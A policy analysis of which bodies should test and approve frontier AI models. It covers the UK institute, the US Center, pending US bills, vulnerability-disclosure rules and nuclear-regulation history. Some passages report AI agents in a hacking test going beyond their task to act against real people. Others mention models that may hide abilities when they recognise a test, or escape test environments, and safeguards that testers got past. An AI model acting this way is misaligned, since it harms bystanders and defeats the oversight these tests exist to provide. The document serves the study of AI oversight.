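Companies publish a "system card" with each major model, describing its abilities and the tests it went through. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 each listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered and none from the Center. This is good evidence that the British testers are skilled but weaker evidence that the Center found nothing, because companies decide whose findings to include, and the White House was restricting what the Center published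 around the time these models came out.

The institute had no say over a model's release, even when it found a flaw. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords exchange about this on June 16, four days after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. A peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards on both models before their launch, some of which could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway, and asked whether ministers would give the institute a legal power to delay launches. The minister confirmed that the tests had taken place but preferred to rely on existing regulators, each handling AI in its own industry. Neither said whether Anthropic had fixed the flaws before the release.

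In August 2026, the institute reported that AI agents with internet access had gone beyond their task during one of its hacking tests and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. The NCSC helped with these changes. GCHQ could have used the incident to argue that civilians should not run such tests, but there is no sign that it did.

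### Budget and staff

| | British institute | The Center |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan |
| Staff | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | About 30 |

The British funding figure of £66 million, about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, comes from the AI Security Institute. Published comparisons with the Center look inconsistent because they use different American figures, not because the gap grew between July and November. In July 2026 Transformer put British funding at almost six times the Center's, counting the Center's $10 million from Congress plus half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. In November the Associated Press article carried by ABC News counted only the $10 million from Congress and put the Center's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The British figure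 is 5.7 times the larger American figure and 8.6 times the smaller one.

Transformer also reported that the institute had more than three times the Center's staff. That figure matches the ratio of the institute's technical staff to the Center's whole workforce. When all staff at both are counted, the institute is between six and seven times as large.

### Seventeen days without new models

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. This mattered little for nearly three years because companies cooperated. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and had changed its defenses because of what they found.

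A year later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organizations without giving it to the institute. Then, on September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An unnamed official said that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). But the institute had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release only three months earlier, so the policy cannot have been very strict. Three more models were affected: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

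The administration had dropped the request by October 11, according to a *Telegraph* report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British government said the institute was testing the latest models, after work with the companies and the US government.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, conclude that the institute can no longer take its early access to models for granted. They propose that it also help private British testing firms become trusted suppliers and do more research on how to verify developers' claims. Both would be useful, but neither replaces early access, because a tester who first sees a model after release cannot get its safeguards changed before the public has it.

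A British law would help only partly. Parliament could require companies to have their models tested before selling them in Britain, which would give the institute some leverage over companies that want British customers. But Parliament could not easily force an American company to disobey the US government, and the company might delay its British launch instead. The dispute over the September request was between two governments, and the institute had almost nothing to bargain with except the quality of its work.

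Some British politicians want more compulsion for other reasons. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than three million sexualized images, and she asked whether the voluntary approach needed a review (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*). Her example weakens the claim that a narrower focus on security is enough, because sexual images were among the crimes ministers had cited when they renamed the institute. The institute itself is not asking for more power. It wrote in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

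### Why is there less fighting?

The institute's budget probably helps, because an office with more than 100 technical staff has something to offer GCHQ, while an office of 30 mostly has to ask for help. But rivals might have been even more eager to take over a richer Center, and the institute's budget is itself a result of political support.

That support has been unusually steady, with three prime ministers from two parties keeping the institute. In August 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser and began splitting her time between the two jobs (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). An agency that wanted to take over the institute's work would have had to argue against someone the prime minister consulted regularly. The Center's directors had no comparable position, and the White House removed one of them in his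 first week.

The institute's formal position is no safer than the Center's, however. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department within days of taking office and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister. The Cabinet Office now also leads efforts to get the civil service to use AI, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Its ministers could therefore find a critical test result inconvenient. The Center also moved closer to its country's leader that autumn, but through informal reporting lines, whereas Burnham's government published its change.

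The design of the intelligence agencies may also matter. GCHQ did not need the institute to have a public role in AI security, because it already had the NCSC, whose staff publish advice and work with companies. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States has both a civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the NSA's own protective branch, and its agencies still fought.

The most convincing explanation is that British agencies have had less to fight over. No British body has the power to block a model, and ministers have not given the institute "red lines" to enforce, although a peer asked for them in the June debate. GCHQ can probably learn most of what it wants about a new model by cooperating with the institute. In Washington the contest became fierce only after officials concluded from Mythos that somebody should review models before release. Controlling the tests then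 began to look like a way to control the market. There may also be more conflict in Britain than the public knows about. Anonymous officials and lawsuits revealed much of the American quarrel, but a dispute involving GCHQ could stay secret for a long time.

In October 2026 ministers said they would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Three ministers could each reasonably claim the job of receiving those reports and deciding what to do about them. Burnham's reorganization put cyber policy in the culture department and the AI institute in the Cabinet Office, which The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) describes as the first separation of the two.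 The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, which answers to the foreign secretary.

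## Proposals for who should hold evaluation authority

In early December 2026, no American law assigned the five powers over an AI model to any agency. The NSA's authority over the danger threshold came from an executive order that any president could cancel. The Commerce Department had taken models off the market using export rules that Congress wrote for other purposes. Members of Congress had written at least seven bills and drafts that would put more of this authority into statute. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire.

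The proposals come down to six arrangements, which some bills combine:

| Who would evaluate models | Main advocates | Expertise | Access to secrets | Likely bias | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Center, fixed in law | House Science Committee; Senators Young and Cantwell | Measuring language models | Limited | Toward keeping companies cooperative | None |
| The NSA or another intelligence agency | National security aides | Hacking and codebreaking | Full | Toward secrecy and its own uses | None of its own; Commerce's export controls in reserve |
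| The Energy Department | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Nuclear weapons, biology, large computers | High | Toward its own AI projects | Fines of at least $1 million a day |
| A regulator | Senator Schiff; Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | It would have to hire | It would need clearances | Toward caution, unless it also promotes the industry | Refusing or halting a release |
| Several agencies, divided by danger | Senators Cantwell and Rounds | Each agency's own | Each agency's own | Different for each danger | Left open |
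| Licensed private auditors | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Specialist firms | Little | Toward the companies that pay them | Companies must hire one |

### Writing the Center into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act would make the smallest change. It would establish the Center in law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. Transformer reported that a House rule had capped the amount at $20 million. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), none of the eleven bills had reached the House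 floor by mid-September.

If such a statute had been in force in June 2026, the officials who told the Center to stop publishing would have had to explain how that instruction complied with it. But authorizing money doesn't guarantee it, since a later budget can provide less. The Center would still depend on companies' goodwill, which gives its staff a reason to word bad results gently.

Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan had proposed a stronger Center in their Great American AI Act. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Trahan's office, describes a Center with $100 million a year through 2029, salaries above the normal government scale, and authority to license private auditors. The Center would have left NIST but stayed in the Commerce Department. They never introduced the draft because it would have overridden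 more state laws than most Democrats would accept. Instead, they have tried to pass parts of it separately.

Transformer also reports that some House members have discussed moving the Center to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because Commerce's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. The AI Security and Innovation Act would require a study of whether the Center should leave NIST.

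### The NSA and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The NSA is good at running hacking tests, but it has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign networks partly by using software flaws that the makers don't know about. If the NSA finds such a flaw while testing an AI model, telling the maker would protect everyone who uses the software, including Americans, but would soon make the flaw useless for spying.

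The government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the current rules in November 2017. They work roughly as follows:

1. An agency that learns of an unknown flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether the flaw affects them and whether they agree with the proposed decision.
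3. If they disagree, their experts have seven business days to reach a consensus.
4. If the experts fail, a board of ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and the Treasury have seats, as do Defense and the CIA.
5. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
6. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If it chooses secrecy, it reviews the choice every year.

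The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and how much intelligence it could provide. The rules favor disclosure, and the NSA has said that it discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws it finds. That figure does not measure how long the agency used them first. According to the *Washington Post*, the NSA used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool that exploited it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and in May criminals used the stolen tool to spread WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals whose computers lacked the patch.

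The process has two gaps that would matter for AI. First, if an agreement with a company or a foreign partner restricts disclosure of a flaw, an agency can keep the flaw out of the ordinary process and report it only to the board's chair. An agreement to test an unreleased model could easily contain such a restriction. Second, the process covers flaws in particular products, so it would not apply to a discovery that a new model is unusually good at finding flaws. The June 2026 order lets the agencies share that kind of discovery "as appropriate".

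The number of flaws is another problem. In 2025 the journalist Kim Zetter reported the first official count of flaws the government had disclosed through the process, which was 39 in fiscal year 2023. The number it kept secret is still classified. Anthropic's Mythos alone found more than 10,000, and a board that meets about once a month could not review even a small share of these one by one.

Still, the process is a useful precedent because it leaves the NSA in charge of finding flaws while giving other departments a vote on who is told about them. A similar board for AI models could let the NSA test for hacking without letting its director make the final decision on what developers and the public learn. The agency's warning about encryption in late 2026 suggests it would sometimes vote for disclosure.

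### The Energy Department

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing AI systems. FedScoop reports that the testing program would cover national security, civil liberties and labor protections. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, developers would have to take part if they trained a system with more than 10^26 operations, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. CongressDocket adds that the department would run classified tests and attack the models with techniques as sophisticated as real jailbreaks. The department would have 90 days to set up the program.

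The Department of Energy has a good claim to the work. It already tests models for nuclear dangers, and its 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 people, according to an earlier Senate bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*. The Center has no comparable laboratories. At a 2023 hearing, a department official pointed out that the laboratories also work for other agencies, especially on biological defense (Nextgov, *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach*, 2023).

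But the department also has agreements with AI companies to build supercomputers, so it would be judging its own partners. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### What happened to the Atomic Energy Commission

The Energy Department descends from an agency that Congress divided partly because it both promoted and regulated the nuclear industry. That agency began with a fight over military control. In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill, drafted in the War Department, for a part-time atomic commission on which serving officers could sit. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb thought military secrecy would ruin their research. Some formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed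 the Federation of American Scientists, to lobby against the bill.

Senator Brien McMahon offered a civilian alternative that December, and President Harry Truman supported it. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 put a commission of five civilians in charge. The armed forces kept a liaison committee whose objections could reach the president, and the law required a military officer to run the commission's weapons division. The military lost the legislative fight but kept a good deal of influence, as the NSA did after 1987.

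The Atomic Energy Commission was under civilian control, but it had conflicting duties. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build nuclear reactors and told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to license it safely. *Controlling the Atom* (1984), by George Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker, historians at the commission's successor, describes how a group of power companies applied in 1956 to build an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's safety advisers reported that there was not enough evidence that the reactor could run safely there. The commission approved construction anyway and declined to publish the advisers' report.

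Congress responded in 1957 by writing the advisory committee into law and requiring it to publish its reports on reactor applications. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. The advisers had asked for more evidence and had not predicted that particular failure, so the accident doesn't settle who was right ten years earlier. But the case shows that commissioners who wanted the industry to succeed could overrule their own experts in private.

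Similar complaints continued in hearings that began in 1972, where several of the Atomic Energy Commission's own experts testified that they had doubts about the emergency cooling systems it had accepted. In October 1974 Congress abolished the commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and an agency that later became part of the Energy Department took over research and weapons. Congress made the split partly because of the conflict of interest and partly because it wanted a single agency for energy research after the 1973 oil embargo.

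Separating the tasks probably created the opposite bias. A regulator that answers only for safety takes the blame for accidents but gets no credit for the electricity that plants produce. In the earlier formula, M is then large compared with B, so the threshold is low. Critics have long blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for slow and expensive licensing. In 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

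### Regulators inside the Commerce Department

Three bills would give the government an explicit power to block a model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them on December 4:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would license models. A company would need approval before each release, and private organizations would do the testing.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models even before employees could use them.
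- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would use private organizations too, but without binding federal safety standards.

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act places the strictest controls on work done before a model exists. The Center could limit how fast a company's models improve. It could also require human oversight of the company's research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other provisions would not apply for 18 months. The bill is the only bipartisan one of the three, with backing from Maloy, a Republican.

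All three proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. Its secretary would both promote the AI industry and decide when to halt its products, much as the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors. A cautious evaluator's report could then go to an official who is also responsible for increasing American sales. Howard Lutnick's conduct in June 2026 suggests that a commerce secretary can be very tough on a company, but he acted with the president's approval against a company the administration disliked. The greater risk is that the secretary would be lenient with favored companies.

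An independent commission with members from both parties and fixed terms would be better protected, though such commissions have less protection than they once did. In June 2025, Trump dismissed Nuclear Regulatory Commission member Christopher Hanson before his term ended. A new commission would also need a few years to hire skilled testers and get them security clearances.

Outside pressure for binding rules has grown. In a September letter, the technology policy group ARI and a broad coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for mandatory government standards and independent audits (ARI, 2026). They also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws. A Senate draft reported that month would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026).

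Anthropic's draft bill is much narrower. Under the confidential text, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill in Congress, and that Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

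Which side must wait while a dispute is resolved matters as much in these proposals as it did in the 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA. The original FRONTIER Act would let the secretary halt a model for up to 45 days while the company objected. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would apparently stay on sale until a judge agreed with the government. That is reasonable if most alarms are false, but a dangerous model that anyone can download would be impossible to recall by the time a judge ruled.

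### Licensed private auditors

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. It depends on "independent verification organizations", private firms that Commerce would license. As the bill's text and Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explain, the system would work like this:

1. A firm applies to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It describes its tests and proves its independence from the AI industry.
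2. Each very large developer hires a licensed firm. "Very large" means more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.
3. The firm can see the developer's unredacted records at any time.
4. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
5. The secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The company can demand a hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

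The firms would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This resembles the comparison of B and M in the earlier formula. But the bill gives no values for the benefits or the harms, so much of the threshold would depend on methods that each firm proposes and the under secretary approves.

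Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, favors the competition because firms could improve their tests without waiting for Congress. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation similarly argues that statutes cannot keep up with technical standards. Both arguments are convincing for testing methods, which change every few months.

The weakness is that the company chooses and pays its auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to mortgage securities whose issuers had chosen and paid them. To counter this pressure, the bill would revoke an auditor's license if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the auditor had warned of the problem and the company had ignored the warning. This would discourage leniency, though the penalty might come only after a disaster. The draft Great American AI Act would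 have weakened that incentive by protecting auditors from claims for losses caused by models they had audited.

Private firms can't see classified information. A private auditor could check whether a model deceives its users, but might not recognize that an answer about a pathogen included the one step that government biologists consider secret.

The proposed office was weak too. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill created the under secretary in one line of its definitions, with no budget or special hiring powers, and never mentioned the Center. The under secretary would still have had to write most of the rules within 180 days. The office could raise the computing threshold for covered models but not lower it, even if companies learned to build dangerous models more cheaply.

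One clause of the July bill would have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have limited the use of export controls, which took Fable 5 off the market. But Lutnick's letter relied on military and emerging-technology rules, so a future secretary could claim to be acting for a reason other than imminent catastrophic risk.

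The White House task force under Jay Clayton has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Hashim and colleagues. If developers comply, they will choose auditors who are not licensed under any federal law, and those auditors will then have an interest in how Congress writes the licensing rules.

### Dividing the tests by danger

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would use several of these testers together. Under her October framework, NIST would set the standards, and government agencies and private groups would continuously test AI systems. A committee aide told Roll Call that national security experts might test whether AI systems help people make biological or nuclear weapons, while private testers might study whether AI agents deceive people or escape from test environments (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal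 testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

On October 13 Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who chairs a Senate cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to Clayton and Michael Kratsios. They asked for faster work on NIST's standards and more money and expertise for the Center, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They also wanted the Center, the Energy Department and its laboratories to be able to test models independently for serious national security risks, and qualified private testers to supplement this work. The letter is not binding, but the Democrats will control Congress from January, and Cantwell may then lead the Commerce Committee.

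This division makes the best use of expertise. It resembles the one in Biden's 2024 memorandum and answers Uren's objection that no single agency knows enough about every danger. Its main problem is that some dangers don't belong clearly to one tester. If an AI agent hacks its way out of a test, the case involves both cybersecurity and loss of control, and each tester may assume the other is responsible. The 2024 memorandum left such a gap for models that act harmfully on their own.

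A lead agency can assign such cases, but it needs enough authority to obtain the other agencies' results. The Center was supposed to have that role under Biden, but the NSA could still withhold classified findings from it. The lead agency also decides which risks get attention first, so an intelligence agency in that role would probably put hacking ahead of biological risks, even if it tested for neither.

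### When a second tester helps

One argument for having two agencies test for the same danger comes from the political scientist Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Landau argued that a government can build a reliable system from unreliable parts if one part still works when another fails, as a car with two brake circuits can stop after losing one. Budget officials, by contrast, usually regard overlap as waste.

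Suppose that two testers each miss 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If either can block a release, a dangerous model gets through only when both miss it:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4 percent

A safe model gets through only when neither flags it, so the share of safe models that they wrongly block is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 0.19, or 19 percent

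Whether this is an improvement depends on how many models are dangerous and how bad each mistake is. If 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, the results are:

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One tester decides | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Either of two can block | 0.4 | 17.1 |
| Both must agree to block | 3.6 | 0.9 |

If either of two testers can block a model, they stop 1.6 more dangerous models than a single tester would, but wrongly block 8.1 more safe ones. The second veto is therefore worthwhile only if a missed danger is at least about five times as bad as a wrong block. In the earlier threshold example, the agency that rated a missed danger at 9 and a wrong block at 1 would want the second veto, and the agency that rated them at 3 and 2 would not.

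The two testers could also report to one official who decides. With the same numbers, a model that both flag has an 88 percent chance of being dangerous. If only one flags it, the chance is 16 percent, and if neither does, it is about half a percent. The two agencies' thresholds were 10 and 40 percent, so they would disagree about exactly the models that only one tester flagged. A second tester gives the official better information, but the official still has to judge how much each mistake matters when the results are split.

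A second tester helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each tester misses 20 percent of dangerous models and their mistakes are independent, the pair misses 4 percent. If the second tester instead misses half of the dangerous models that the first one missed, the pair misses 10 percent. This overlap is likely if the testers share test questions, or if a model recognizes both tests and hides its abilities. If the second tester only repeats the first one's work, the pair still misses 20 percent.

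Agencies may also try less hard when someone else is checking. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) uses game theory to study how many agencies a political leader should assign to a task when the agencies have aims of their own. Ting found that several agencies can help a leader whose aims differ from theirs. They help less if even one agency already wants much the same as the leader, and they can do worse than a single agency because each leaves the effort to the others. In the example, if each tester relaxed until it missed 45 percent of dangerous models, the pair would together miss about 20 percent, the same as one careful tester, but would cost twice as much.

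The Federation of American Scientists proposed a second check on the NSA in its October 2026 paper, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. The federation objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert in a position to catch errors. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers as assessors. These are nonprofit organizations that work mainly for the government and have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

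The research centers do not depend on developers' money, so they would be independent of the companies, but they would be less independent of the NSA. One center on the federation's list, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, does mathematical research under the NSA's sponsorship. Its staff might well share the agency's methods and blind spots, and they would have reason not to embarrass their main customer. By Landau's reasoning, a center that worked mostly for the Energy Department would be a better second tester.

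The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. This would be easier to adopt because the criteria would describe what a hospital or power company must do to qualify, without revealing anything about the secret tests.

### Power by power

The bills assign the powers very differently:

| Proposal | Who tests | Who sets the threshold | Who can stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
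|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The Center, with companies' consent | Nobody | Nobody | Approved by House Science in June; not on the House floor by mid-September |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed auditors and the Center | Companies, with auditors checking | Courts, if a company breaks the law | Draft, never introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed auditors | Auditors, within a general legal standard | Commerce secretary | In two House committees; Trahan has revised it without Obernolte |
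| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy | Left largely to Energy | Companies could not sell untested models | In the Senate since September 2025 |
| MONITOR Act | Private organizations | New Commerce regulator | The same regulator | Recently introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Government | Commerce secretary | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without licenses | Courts, case by case | A court | Not introduced; under revision |

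Access to models is the easiest power to assign. A company should have to deliver an unreleased model to only one office, because each extra copy increases the risk of theft. The Center has the most experience receiving models. It also has no use for them beyond testing, whereas the NSA might want them for its own operations. A law would have to require delivery, since a company with a dangerous model has the most reason to refuse.

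Testing benefits most from having several agencies involved. The NSA should clearly do the classified hacking tests, and the Department of Energy should do the nuclear ones. A second tester makes most sense for dangers that could kill many people if missed, such as biological weapons, because missing one is far more than five times as bad as a wrong block.

Testers can estimate the chance of harm, but they have no special knowledge of how much delay the public should accept to avoid it. That is a reason to have someone who answers to voters set the threshold, using the testers' estimates, and not to let the NSA or a private auditor set it alone. None of the bills states explicitly how bad a missed danger is compared with a mistaken block.

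The government needs to be able to block a release quickly, but its decision should be reviewed soon afterward. The FRONTIER Act allows temporary orders subject to a hearing and court review, which meets both needs better than an export letter with a 90-minute deadline or a rule requiring the government to win in court first. The act's main defect is that it gives this power to the commerce secretary, who also promotes trade. A separate regulator would remove that conflict, but Congress would have to make it accountable for needless delays as well as accidents.

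The best precedent for requiring evaluators to publish their findings is the 1957 US law on nuclear reactors. Congress left licensing decisions with the Atomic Energy Commission but required the commission's safety advisers to publish their advice. If whoever tests AI models had a similar duty, with an exception for classified details, officials could still overrule the testers, but not in private.
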